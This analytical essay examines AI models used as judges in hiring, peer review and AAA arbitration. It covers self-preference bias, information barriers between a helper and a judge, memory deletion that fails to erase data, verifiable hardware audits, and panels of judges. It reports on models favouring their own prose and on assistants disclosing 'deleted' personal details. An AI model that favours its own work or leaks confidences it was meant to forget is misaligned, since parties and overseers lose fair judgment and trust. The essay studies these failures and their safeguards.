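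Averaged over three judges, résumés with the judge's own summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, depending on the occupation. The advantage was largest in business jobs such as sales and accounting, and smallest in fields such as agriculture and car repair. The paper does not make clear whether these figures are relative increases or gaps in percentage points, and elsewhere it uses "more likely" for the latter. If 60% is a relative increase, about 2.5 of the four shortlist places went to the model's summaries and 1.5 to the human ones. If it is a gap of 60 percentage points, the split was 3.5 to 0.5.

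The simulation also assumes that exactly half the pool used the judge's model. In real hiring, the advantage would depend on how many applicants used it, and would vanish if all of them did. Employers also don't see each candidate twice.

### An instruction and a panel

Xu and colleagues tried two remedies. First, they instructed the judge to look only at the résumé's content and not to consider or infer whether a person or an AI had written it. Second, they had the judge vote in a panel with the two small Llama models, and the majority decided.

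| Judge | Gap with no remedy | Gap with the instruction | Gap with the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 | 61 | 30 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79 | 30 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 | 60 | 29 |

The instruction worked well for Llama and poorly for DeepSeek. GPT-4o's gap fell to 61 points, but it still picked its own summary about four times in five.

The panel looks better, but two coins could have done much of its work. Suppose GPT-4o votes with two coin tosses. The majority picks GPT-4o's summary if GPT-4o does and at least one coin agrees, or if GPT-4o doesn't and both coins do:

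0.91 × 0.75 + 0.09 × 0.25 = 0.705

That is 70.5% against 29.5%, a gap of 41 points, half of the original 82. The coins halve the bias because they outvote the judge a quarter of the time, whether or not it is right. The smaller Llama model's choices were themselves close to random, since the measured features of the summaries explained almost none of them. Xu and colleagues report how far the bias fell, but not whether the panel chose better summaries. An employer who wants to stop losing good candidates would need to know whether it did before adopting the panel.

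All nine models are now old. Xu and colleagues reply that their concern is with models writing and judging the same documents, and that this arrangement will outlast any version. In the medical experiment by Ansari and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 also favoured their own answers, which is some reason to agree, but an employer can't infer from that how large the gap would be on résumés today.

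### Authors and referees with the same assistant

In peer review, other researchers judge a paper before a journal or conference decides whether to accept it. An author might have ChatGPT tidy the introduction, and a referee might later upload the paper to ChatGPT and ask it to list the paper's weaknesses, without either knowing that the other had used it.

People commonly use AI both to write papers and to review them, according to figures collected in *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (Lu, Luo and Yu, 2026). A detection program found at least one AI-written passage in roughly a quarter of papers in a leading American series of economics working papers. At ICLR 2026, a large machine learning conference, another detector classified roughly a fifth of reviews as entirely AI-written and over half as at least partly AI-written. Detectors make mistakes, and these figures don't measure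 how often an author and a referee used the same model.

Rules on AI in peer review vary widely. The computer vision conference CVPR bans reviewers from using models, while NeurIPS 2026 has deployed them itself. The *Journal of Finance* lets referees draft reports with AI if they check the facts and take responsibility, and *Contemporary Accounting Research* forbids referees to use it at all. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) note in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that some reviewers use AI against explicit guidance. An author who submits a paper to a conference with a ban may therefore still have it judged by a model, without being told.

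### One labelled AI review for every paper

The AAAI-26 conference used AI openly in peer review. Biswas and colleagues report that each of the 22,977 papers that entered full review received one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. The AI review contained no score or recommendation, and it replaced no human reviewer. Generating all the AI reviews took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper, which OpenAI covered with donated credits.

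The system examined a paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in turn, and could run code to test the mathematics and search the web for related work. It then drafted a review, criticised its own draft and revised it. This gave it a small double role as both writer and judge of the review, in a setup much like the one where Khullar and colleagues found models lenient. The organisers added a separate quality check, and a person looked at the cases it flagged.

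In 5,834 survey responses, authors and committee members rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine questions. The largest gap was for finding technical errors, at 0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2. Respondents also thought the AI reviews focused more on minor issues and contained more technical errors of their own. About 54% called the AI reviews useful and 20% did not. Among the reviewers and senior committee members, 13.8% said the AI review had changed their view of the paper.

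That last figure and the lack of a score both limit how much harm a biased review could have done. But the survey measured whether people liked the reviews, and people can like a biased review. An author whose paper got a favorable review because the model was biased toward its prose style would have no reason to complain. The survey was also voluntary, and authors were more enthusiastic than the committee members who had to use the reviews.

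### Where a taste for familiar prose could enter

Another experiment, by Lu and colleagues, suggests which part of a referee's judgment would be most exposed. They had GPT-4o referee finance papers presented at conferences in 2024, then checked which papers appeared in the three top finance journals within two years. GPT-4o's training data ended before the conferences, and it refereed each paper in a fresh session.

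A paper that scored one standard deviation higher was 44% more likely to appear in a top journal, an increase of 2.9 percentage points on a base rate of 6.5%. The scores for correctness and exposition (how clearly the paper is written) predicted this outcome, but those for originality and significance did not. GPT-5's scores showed the same pattern. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model can do the technical check while people judge whether the research matters.

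Self-preference would most easily affect judgments of exposition. The overall scores were also very close together, averaging 81.9 out of 100 with a standard deviation of 2.4. If a model gave its own prose a one-point bonus, the paper's score would rise by about 0.4 standard deviations. Most of these papers were written when AI-written passages were still uncommon, so the clarity score may have measured clarity more accurately than it would now.

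A conference could test for such a bonus. It would have models A and B each reword the same papers without changing the content, and have both review both versions. Then

own-prose bonus = ½ × [(A's score for A's version − A's score for B's) + (B's score for B's version − B's score for A's)]

Suppose A gives its own version 82 and B's 80, while B gives its own version 81 and A's 80. The average bonus each model gives its own version is ½ × (2 + 1) = 1.5 points. If A wrote better, both reviewers would mark its version up and the effect would cancel out, as would any difference in how strict the reviewers are overall. Adding the authors' original text as a third version would show whether the models also prefer each other's prose to a person's, which the résumé experiment left open.

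### How the AI Arbitrator reaches an award

The American Arbitration Association opened its AI Arbitrator in November 2025 for two-party construction disputes that can be decided from documents alone. The product's web page, *AI Arbitrator*, now lists commercial cases as well. The association trained the original system on more than 1,500 construction awards, according to its *AAA-ICDR® to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution*.

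Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), the builder would file his claim online and pay $2,500. The owner would have ten business days to agree. If the owner refused and the contract called for arbitration by the association, the case would go through the ordinary process.

Each side then uploads its arguments, evidence and legal authority, and the builder may reply. The AI summarises the claims, exhibits and law, builds a timeline and describes the main issues. Both sides can correct the summaries or comment on them. The AI also picks a human arbitrator from the association's roster, and a party can object to the choice.

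Next, the AI analyses the key issues for the human arbitrator and drafts an award with brief reasons. The arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft, and then signs and issues the final version. The arbitrator has little time, because the award is due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments.

The association stresses that a human always decides, but its rules have the parties consent to the AI making "a preliminary decision in the case". Although both can be true, the arbitrator sees the AI's figure before choosing hers, and it may influence her. Judges' awards moved towards settlement figures they were legally required to disregard, and this arbitrator is supposed to take the draft seriously. The parties never see the draft or the issue analysis, so they can't tell how much she changed.

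Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* describes an apparently novel Canadian decision that set aside an arbitration award because of overreliance on AI. The article also raises the question of how anyone could detect such overreliance in an award with no obvious errors.

The AI Arbitrator helps both sides in a case equally by summarising each side's papers and showing each side the result. Help for one side alone comes from a different product.

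### A private trial run

In March 2026 the American Arbitration Association (2026) announced the Resolution Simulator, a tool for one party alone that "uses the same reasoning and analysis as the AI Arbitrator". The association's page for the tool, *Resolution Simulator*, gave August as the launch month and described four steps: the user uploads materials for both sides, checks the AI's list of issues, receives an analysis with references to the documents, and gets a simulated decision. No human arbitrator takes part, and the decision is not binding. A party can use the tool before, during or outside a real arbitration.

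The page calls the tool "neutral by design" because it weighs both sides' arguments, but the builder supplies the owner's arguments as well as his own. If he leaves out the owner's photographs of cracked plaster, even an impartial simulation will overestimate his chances.

The American Arbitration Association is firm that the AI Arbitrator and the Simulator are separate products. Its June 2026 article, *The AAA® AI Arbitrator*, describes the AI Arbitrator as part of a process that resolves a dispute between two parties, and the Simulator as an aid to one party's planning and settlement preparation. This description distinguishes the products' purposes but doesn't establish where uploaded documents go.

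The rules for the American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator allow the AI and the human arbitrator to consider only what the parties submit in the case. They also provide for confidentiality and describe the AI's access to case data as "limited and secure". The association's *AI Arbitrator* feature on guardrails likewise states that the system analyses only the materials submitted in each case.

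If the association applies these rules as written, the builder's private upload can't count as evidence against him. But the rules don't mention the Simulator, and the Simulator's page doesn't rule out the AI Arbitrator having access to uploads. The page also doesn't specify how long the association keeps uploads or whether later versions of either system may be trained on them.

Disclosure is similarly uneven. The human arbitrator must disclose any interest in the outcome and any past relationship with a party. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitration Explained* adds that arbitrators should generally disclose outside AI tools that materially affect the process or their reasoning. The rules don't require a party to disclose that it has already run the case through the Simulator, so the owner may never learn that the builder did.

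### A leak and a rehearsal

When an arbitrator meets one party alone, each may learn something from the other. Keeping the Simulator's data away from the AI Arbitrator prevents the arbitrator from learning anything this way, but the party may still learn something from using the Simulator.

A leak would occur if the builder uploaded his note about the doubtful invoice and the AI Arbitrator later had it in its context. Keeping the assistant's context strictly separate from the arbitrator's prevents this.

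Even without a leak, the builder can rehearse his case before a judge with the same reasoning, see how it responds, and change the case before filing it. Much of this is harmless or even helpful. If the simulated decision disallows an item because there is no delivery note, he can find the note or drop the item, and the real arbitrator gets a sounder claim. Lawyers have long rehearsed cases before colleagues for the same reason, but a colleague can't reproduce the actual judge's habits.

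Suppose the builder writes ten equally sound versions of his claim, and the Simulator awards them 80,000 dollars on average, with a standard deviation of 5,000. The best of ten typically comes out about 1.54 standard deviations above the average, here at about 87,700. Part of that lead is luck that another run would not repeat. If half of the variance comes from a lasting taste for certain wording, he can expect to keep half of the lead in the real draft award:

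1.54 × 5,000 × 0.5 ≈ 3,850 dollars

The numbers are invented, and the facts of the case haven't changed. The human arbitrator could remove the extra money, but she sees only the version that won. The builder might also copy the Simulator's phrasing into his claim, in which case the AI Arbitrator would be reading text written by a closely related model.

The law firm Dechert already advises parties to organise their submissions to the AI Arbitrator "with AI readability in mind". The Mondaq copy of its article also mentions using the Simulator for a trial run.

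If the owner also rehearsed, the two sides' advantages might roughly cancel out, but the owner would have to know about the tool and be able to pay for it, and the association designed it for legal teams and businesses. A large contractor with fifty such disputes a year would also learn how the system tends to judge them far better than a homeowner with one.

### Whether a preview helps the parties settle

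The association argues that a party who uses the Simulator to see how an arbitrator might rule can choose a better route, including settlement or mediation, before spending money on a fight. This is plausible, because many disputes go on when both sides expect to win.

Suppose the builder expects an award of 95,000 dollars and the owner expects 60,000, and each would spend 5,000 on the arbitration. The builder won't take less than 90,000 and the owner won't pay more than 65,000, so they can't agree. Now suppose both see a credible preview of the award, at 80,000. The builder will take anything above 75,000 and the owner will pay anything up to 85,000, so they can settle.

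But the Simulator shows its preview to only one party. If only the builder sees the 80,000, he comes down to 75,000 while the owner stays at 65,000, and they still have no deal. He could show the owner the preview, but the owner has good reason to distrust one based on documents that the builder selected. A preview based on only the builder's documents could even do harm by persuading him that he is owed the full 100,000.

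Wolters Kluwer's *The Neutral in the Machine?* also warns that a richer party might use a simulated decision to force a poorer one to settle. It compares the Simulator with SCC Express, a service from the Stockholm Chamber of Commerce's arbitration institute. Both parties must agree to use SCC Express, and a named human expert hears them both and gives a non-binding assessment within 21 days. The parties may then agree to appoint that expert as arbitrator to turn the assessment into an enforceable award.

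SCC Express therefore also lets the person who gave the preview become the judge, but both sides present their own case to her and see what she thinks of it, and either can refuse to let her rule. It costs more than an AI simulation, and a party who wants a frank opinion on a weak claim would be unlikely to ask for it in front of the other side. The Simulator serves that party well, but it would do more to help the two sides settle if the builder and the owner could each upload their own documents and read the same decision.

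## Keeping what the helper learned from the judge

A mediator who has heard that the builder would accept $60,000 can't forget it, so the rules for human neutrals can only govern what she does next. When the judge is an AI model, the tribunal can keep the remark out of its input. That is safer than telling the model to ignore the remark, since such instructions often fail.

An information barrier stops what the helper learned from reaching the judge. The tribunal builds one by opening a fresh context, switching off shared memory, passing on only a record both sides have agreed on, removing earlier scores and authors' names, and logging everything the judge receives.

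### A fresh context without shared memory

A model that judges in a fresh context does not see the builder's admissions or the hour of friendly help. It also avoids the position in the conversation that makes a model lenient towards its own work. Software developers already review programs this way. Anthropic's *Best practices*, a guide to the coding agent Claude Code, recommends giving a reviewer only the changes to the program and the criteria for judging them, not the reasoning behind the changes. The guide warns that a reviewer told to find gaps will usually report some even when the work is sound. A tribunal would therefore do better to ask the model whether the documents support each item than what is wrong with the claim.

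Google publishes a more elaborate workflow, the Elephant-Goldfish Model, based on the essay *Elephants, Goldfish and the New Golden Age of Software Engineering* (2026). A long conversation (the elephant) produces a software design, and fresh sessions (the goldfish) review it. *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (Farrag, 2026) compared the model's five review stages with a single fresh review of the same document. The five stages took five times as long and found slightly fewer of the planted faults, 45% compared with 50%.

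The measured gain from a fresh context is also modest. Anthropic's guide gives no figure, and Song found no clear advantage over a single review in the original session. Fresh reviews caught 40% of the critical errors and reviews in the original session caught 32%, but Song did not test whether the difference could be due to chance. The stronger argument for a fresh context is that it keeps the judge from seeing what the party told the helper in confidence, whether or not it finds more mistakes.

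A new conversation can start with information from earlier ones. Claude Code reads a file called CLAUDE.md at the start of every conversation, so a note there about the 60,000 dollars would reach each new reviewer. Stored memory in chat products can do the same, and deleting it doesn't reliably remove the information. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) gave five commercial assistants the personal details of invented users, deleted all memory and chat history, and then asked about the details. On average, the assistants still disclosed them in some answers, with rates ranging from 2.1% for Claude to 17.8% for ChatGPT. Before deletion, specific questions revealed about 21 percentage points more of the details than the products' memory pages displayed. A builder whose memory page is blank therefore can't conclude that the product has stored nothing about him.

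Deletion fails partly because products make new records out of old ones. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) notes that deleting a fact leaves behind the summaries and search indexes derived from it. In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) gave a small Qwen model a secret code, let the system write a summary, and deleted the original message. A single question then recovered the code in about two thirds of cases, compared with none for matched systems that had never held it. The summary copied the original text, so the result shows how a leak can happen rather than how often commercial products leak.

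The tribunal should therefore run the judge from an account that neither party has used, with memory switched off, instead of trying to clean an old account. It should also restrict the judge's tools. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) points out that an agent can recover information it no longer stores by searching, querying a database or following an old link. A judge with access to the builder's shared folder might find the builder's notes there.

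Even with a clean account, the judge runs on the same weights as the helper, so it has the same taste in prose and the same blind spots. The company may also still have the builder's conversation. If it later trains a model on that conversation, starting a fresh context won't undo the training, so he should switch off training before he confides anything.

### The agreed record

Whoever selects the judge's documents can undo the barrier between the helper and the judge. The simplest rule is to give the judge only what both parties have seen, so that each side can answer everything the judge might use. In the builder's case, the record would include the contract, invoices, delivery notes, photographs, messages between the two sides, the claim and the reply.

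This rule excludes any briefing that the helper writes for the judge alone. A briefing could reveal confidential information without stating it, for example by describing one invoice as "the builder's weakest item". Searching the text for the secret itself is not enough either. In another test by Saleh and colleagues, the complete code no longer appeared anywhere, but its parts remained in separate records along with a rule for combining them. Three models reconstructed it in 62% to 99% of cases. Similarly, a reference to "the builder's minimum" in one note and "60% of the claim" in another would let the judge work out the minimum.

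The tribunal should also remove earlier scores and verdicts, because an irrelevant earlier score can lower a new one. This includes any simulated award the builder received when testing his claim. Removing authors' names blocks the effect of labels such as "your own work", but the wording may still reveal the author. The tribunal should also remove file properties and tracked changes, since they may name the program that drafted the document.

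A log makes mistakes traceable, though it doesn't prevent them by itself. It should contain the exact text the judge received, including any hidden instructions, along with the model's version and settings, the tools it could use and its full output. Saleh and colleagues found that when the system had recorded which summaries came from which message, deleting or rebuilding every affected summary reduced recovery of the secret to zero. Their records were complete, which real ones may not be. If someone later finds the 60,000 dollar figure in an exhibit, the tribunal can use the log to identify which rulings it could have affected and run the case again without it.

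### When the barrier excludes too much

A judge can also receive too little information. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes an AI assistant that retrieved three passages about the cost of adding a second floor to a house, then answered that the passages didn't give a cost. A judge that read only the answer found nothing wrong in three attempts. When it also had the passages, it pointed out that one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

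Kumar and colleagues measured what a judge needs using 166 answers from a collection in which people had marked the errors. They varied four factors: whether the judge had the question, whether it had the source passages, whether it had a list of specific requirements, and whether it was a language model or a simpler program that checks if one text supports another. This gave 16 combinations. They then calculated each factor's Shapley value, which is its average effect over every possible order of adding the factors.

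Access to the source raised the language model's recall, the share of marked errors it found, by 32.2 percentage points. The list of requirements reduced its false alarms the most, by 3.59 per error-free answer. Including the question did not improve recall or reduce false alarms.

The 0.322 figure warrants some caution. Kumar and colleagues calculated it after their original prediction, which covered all four factors, had failed. Across all four, the choice of judging program accounted for more of the difference in recall than the source did. The figure also depends on a lenient test of whether a complaint matches a marked error. With a stricter test and a larger set of the same kind of answers, the source made no significant difference to recall.

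Better evidence comes from a separate test on 1,100 human-labeled factual claims, which needed no such matching. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, three judges whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17 scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The cheapest judge with the document beat the most expensive one without it, so a tribunal that omits the contract to save money can't make up the lost accuracy by using a better model.

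The judge may not need every page. When Kumar and colleagues supplied only the source sentences closest to each statement, about 11% of the text, the judge kept 98% of its recall, though false alarms rose slightly. Numbering the source sentences and requiring a citation for each complaint reduced false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer. In a dispute, however, the choice of which sentences to supply can favour one side, so it is safer to supply the whole record and ask for numbered citations.

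Extra material can also mislead the judge. On news summaries, adding a correct reference summary to the original article made the judge wrongly flag 70% of accurate sentences, up from 31%, apparently because it treated anything missing from the reference as an error. A reference did help on questions with one right answer. So a tribunal could usefully give the judge a checked calculation of the interest due, but a sample of a well-written claim might lead the judge to penalise a claim that is merely different.

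Farrag tested how much is lost when the reviewer doesn't see the drafting conversation. He planted nine faults in each of 47 public software designs and supplied an invented conversation in which a developer had agreed on the details. Claude Opus then reviewed each design in a fresh session, with or without that conversation.

| Planted fault | Found with the conversation | Found with the document alone |
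|---|---|---|
| An agreed decision is missing | 94.8% | 62.4% |
| The document contradicts an agreement | 98.3% | 0.2% |
| The error is visible in the document | 87.5% | 88.4% |

The 0.2% is low by design because Farrag discarded contradictions that a reviewer could find from the document alone. The difference in missing decisions is more informative, since a careful reader can sometimes notice that one is missing.

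The conversation did not measurably hurt the reviewer's search for visible errors, even though the prompt presented it as the reviewer's own earlier exchange. This doesn't show that a judge can safely stay in a real drafting conversation, because the reviewer had not written the design. Khullar and colleagues found that leniency mostly disappears when the work is someone else's.

Song also tested a middle option, giving a fresh reviewer the original request along with the finished work. This reviewer scored somewhat lower than one given only the work, though the difference was not statistically significant. The original request may reveal little about what people decided later.

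A tribunal needs the part of a conversation that shows what the two parties agreed with each other. If the owner texted the builder that he could finish two weeks late, the judge needs that message to assess a deduction for delay, but not the builder's private remark that he had taken another job that fortnight. Farrag suggests replacing the full conversation with a short record of decisions. He did not test this, but in a dispute each side could check the record for omissions before the judge received it.

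### How a party could verify the barrier

The builder has little reason to confide in the assistant if he can't check that the barrier works. The easiest check is the log, where both parties could read the exact text the judge received and compare it with the agreed record. They could also run that text through the same model several times to see whether the award falls within the usual range. But the tribunal's operator produces the log and could leave something out.

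A planted fact can test the system without relying on the operator's word. An auditor would give the helper the same invented case twice, once with a private settlement figure and once without, and send both through the barrier. The awards should be the same on average. Suppose they vary with a standard deviation of 5,000 dollars and the auditor runs each version 50 times. The standard error of the difference is then

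5,000 × √(1/50 + 1/50) = 1,000 dollars

A drift of 10,000 dollars would be unmistakable, while one of 1,000 could easily be chance. This test can detect whether the judge used what the helper learned without saying so, which a search of the judge's reasons can't. But it shows only how the system behaved during the audit, and the operator could treat the builder's case differently.

Specialised hardware can provide evidence about the case itself. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a computer that the machine's own operator can't read or alter. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, run language models inside one and have the hardware sign a statement of what happened. In simplified form, the statement is

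signature = Sign(Hash(instructions, inputs, model, output), random number)

A hash is a short fingerprint of a text or file that changes if even one character does. The person checking supplies the random number, so the operator can't reuse an old signature. The builder and the owner can each compute the hash of the agreed record to confirm that this record, and not a version with an added note, produced the award.

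The parties still have to trust the company that made the hardware, and Duddu and He don't address side channels, which are indirect leaks such as patterns in power use. They tested models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones. A commercial developer would also have to publish a fingerprint of its model, though not the weights. The signature proves only what went into the model, not that the record was complete or that the model judged it well.

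### An intermediary that forgets

The same hardware allows a form of mediation that is impossible with people. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025) proposes using a capable model as a trusted third party if it keeps nothing between sessions and the parties can verify where information flows. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to an inventor who must describe an invention to sell it but fears that the buyer will copy it. Each side sends an AI agent into the protected environment. If the agents reach a deal, the invention and the payment change hands; otherwise, the system deletes the session. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) gives the example of an AI system that screens blood donors and deletes what it learned about those it turns down.

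In the building dispute, a model could hear what each side says in confidence inside such an environment and look for a settlement. If the talks failed, the environment would delete everything, and a judge in a fresh context would decide the case from the agreed record. The parties could speak as candidly as in a caucus without facing a judge who remembered what they said. No one has tested this for disputes, and the work by Stephenson and colleagues is an economic model, not an experiment.

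They do allow for hardware that fails. Suppose the parties split a secret so that *k* hardware providers would have to collude to read it, and each provider's part in a breach has a probability *p* of being detected. Each provider would gain a share of the secret's value if nobody noticed, and otherwise pay a penalty. Collusion doesn't pay as long as

value of the secret ≤ penalty × *k* × (1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*) ÷ (1 − *p*)^*k*

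With three providers, a 30% chance of detection for each and a $20,000 penalty, the limit is about $115,000. (The paper writes the chance of detection in two inconsistent ways, and this calculation uses the one in its final formula.) The builder's lowest figure is worth at most $40,000 to the owner ($100,000 minus $60,000), so it would be safe under these invented numbers.

People may also let their own AI agents decide what to reveal, and those agents don't reliably recognise a safe environment. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, had ten models play an inventor's agent and scored how much each disclosed from 0 to 1. The average was 0.30 when the prompt said the conversation was not in protected hardware and 0.45 when it said it was. A simulated hardware check that passed raised the average only to 0.47, and three models, including GPT-4o, disclosed less after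 it. When the check failed, all ten disclosed less, and the average fell to 0.09. A builder's agent might therefore withhold the doubtful invoice from a secure mediator, or reveal it to an insecure one because the prompt said it was safe.

### Which med-arb safeguards carry over

The safeguards for human neutrals mostly address the neutral's memory of what they learned while helping a party. If a barrier keeps that information from an AI judge, each safeguard has to do something different.

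| Safeguard | Purpose with a human neutral | Does the purpose carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Lets a party refuse a neutral who has heard its secrets | Partly. It now mainly concerns what the barrier leaves in place, such as the same weights and company |
| Disclosure to the other side | Lets that side answer what the neutral heard | Yes, but for the judge's whole context. There are no confidences in it to disclose |
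| No private sessions | Keeps the neutral from hearing what the other side can't answer | Yes for the judge, no for the helper |
| A separate neutral | Gives the decision to someone who heard nothing | A fresh context does this for confidences, but not for shared tastes and blind spots |

For consent to be useful, the builder should know before he confides in an assistant whether the same model may judge him. A second consent, like the one in New South Wales, would let both parties inspect the record and the log before the judge begins.

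Extending the ban on private sessions to the helper would be a significant loss. In Yang and Nyarko's experiment, one agent interviewed each side in private, and a second used both transcripts to draft a new agreement for each pair, which most pairs accepted. An agent imposing a decision would have to start without the transcripts.

### The barrier in the builder's case

For the builder's dispute, the tribunal opens its own account, switches off memory and web access, and gives the judge the agreed record with numbered passages. It withholds the builder's chat, his earlier drafts and the assistant's name. Before the judge starts, both parties read the instructions it will follow. The judge must answer the same questions about every invoice: whether the contract covers the work, whether there is evidence that the builder did it, and whether the amount is right. It must cite a passage for each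 answer.

The 60,000 dollars can no longer lower the award. The builder's remark about the owner's earlier contractors can't affect the award either, unless he includes the remark in the claim, where the owner can answer it.

The doubtful invoice is harder, because the barrier keeps true and relevant information from the judge. The judge can still ask for a delivery note, as long as both sides see the request and the reply. If the builder has no note, the judge can refuse the item without learning that he doubted it. If the papers look complete and the owner doesn't object, the builder may receive money he isn't owed. A court that never heard his private talk with a lawyer could make the same mistake, and the legal system accepts that risk so that people can speak frankly to their lawyers.

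The barrier does nothing about the misread interest clause, because the judge still runs on the weights that misread it.

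## Using a different model or a panel as the judge

The tribunal can address the blind spots and preferences in prose style that remain in a fresh context by using a different model, using several models at once, or correcting the verdict.

### A judge from another developer

The simplest change is to use another company's model. It didn't write the claim, so it can't recognise the text as its own, and it may read the clause correctly. The tribunal should still check that the two products don't run on the same model.

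A new judge also has its own leanings. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* describes a test on 99 real disputes between customers and Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange. Each model followed the decision rules that human jurors had used. ChatGPT 5.5 ruled for the customer in three cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 14, which was closer to the jurors' decisions. When the researchers switched to Claude Opus 4.8, 11 outcomes changed, ten of them to favour the company. The newer version required more proof from customers and interpreted ambiguous contract terms in the company's favour.

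The builder also has to prove his case, so he might do worse before the newer version even though neither version has anything to do with his claim. A contractor who knew of such tendencies could specify a favourable model in its contracts. The article therefore proposes that each case record identify the model and version, and that parties be allowed to object to a model as they can to an arbitrator.

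### Why different models make the same mistakes

An outside judge helps with blind spots only if it makes different mistakes from the drafter. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on one large set of multiple-choice questions and 349 models on another. When two models both got a question wrong in the first set, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random picks among the three wrong options. In the second set, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

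People's wrong answers would also match more often than chance, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. But the more accurate two models were, the more often their mistakes matched, even when the models came from different companies. Sharing a company mattered surprisingly little. After adjusting for accuracy, two models from the same company matched only about two percentage points more often in the first set, and about seven in the second. A model from Google and one from a company called Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time.

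Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure of similarity that allows for accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree. If each is right 80% of the time on four-option questions, both will be right 64% of the time and will pick the same wrong option 1.3% of the time, so they will agree 65.3% of the time by chance. If they actually agree 75% of the time, their similarity is (0.75 − 0.653) ÷ (1 − 0.653), or 0.28. The full measure uses the probability each model gives to every option, not just its final choice. Among 130 models, similarity between different developers' models rose with accuracy.

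The researchers then had nine models mark free-text answers by 39 models to 8,707 hard questions, without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, and the link remained after controlling for accuracy, with correlations from 0.35 to 0.65. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the small Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's. On the multiple-choice version, Llama 3.1 70B had been right 51% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 41%.

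A judge without an answer key will tend to accept the answer it would have given, so it will tend to mark a mistake it shares as correct. That alone could produce much of this pattern, even if the judge has no preference for familiar text. Goel and colleagues point out that they have shown only a correlation. Either way, the owner faces the same risk that another company's model will accept the wrong interest date because it misreads the clause in the same way.

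### A weaker outsider or a stronger relative

If the model that drafted the claim is also the best available judge, choosing a different judge means using a weaker one. Kim and colleagues used the answers of each company's most accurate model as the key for marking other models. This inflated the scores of models weaker than the judge, because they often shared its mistakes. It also lowered the scores of stronger models, because their correct answers were marked wrong when the judge had answered incorrectly. A weak outside judge might therefore reject a sound but difficult part of the builder's claim.

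An experiment in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2025) shows the drawback of keeping the stronger judge. Five models answered questions about long passages, gave their reasons, and judged pairs of answers. DeepSeek-V3 judged more accurately than Llama 4 Scout overall, but less accurately when its own answer was wrong. Some of that lower accuracy is probably ordinary misjudgment. When Roytburg and colleagues applied their control to three models on the same reading task, the two smaller ones showed no excess preference for their own wrong answers, and Llama 4 Scout showed an excess of 6.5 percentage points.

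Invented figures for 100 disputes show how the two costs compare.

| Judge | Wrongly favours the builder | Wrongly favours the owner | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model that drafted the claims | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Much weaker outside model | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Slightly weaker outside model | 6 | 6 | 12 |

Even the owners should prefer the biased strong model to the much weaker outsider, because they would lose 8 cases unfairly instead of 10. GPT-5 was a real example of a biased but accurate judge in programming. The choice between the biased model and the slightly weaker outsider is harder, because the outsider makes two more mistakes in total but its mistakes fall evenly on both sides. A tribunal could reasonably accept the extra mistakes, since owners have little reason to agree to a procedure that predictably leans against them.

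### From one judge to a panel

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) popularized the idea of letting a panel of models vote. It compared a panel of three small models from different families, Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5, with the much larger GPT-4. The judges decided whether answers to three sets of factual questions matched a reference. The table gives their agreement with human judges, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

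| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Claude 3 Haiku alone | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Panel of three | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.87 |

The panel cost a seventh to an eighth as much as GPT-4. It also scored more even-handedly. On one harder set of questions, its errors in estimating different models' accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.2 points, against 6.1 for GPT-3.5 alone. But the panel barely beat its best member, and the comparison put GPT-4 at a disadvantage, since telling GPT-4 not to overthink raised its agreement on Natural Questions from 0.63 to 0.73. The experiment is better evidence that small models can do simple matching than that voting improves their judgments.

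How much voting helps depends on whether the judges make mistakes on the same cases. Suppose three judges are each wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when exactly two judges are wrong or all three are:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

If three judges each get 20% of cases wrong and their errors are independent, a panel that decides by majority vote gets 10.4% wrong, about half as many as one judge. If the three always err together, the panel still gets 20% wrong, and the tribunal has paid for three judges without gaining any accuracy.

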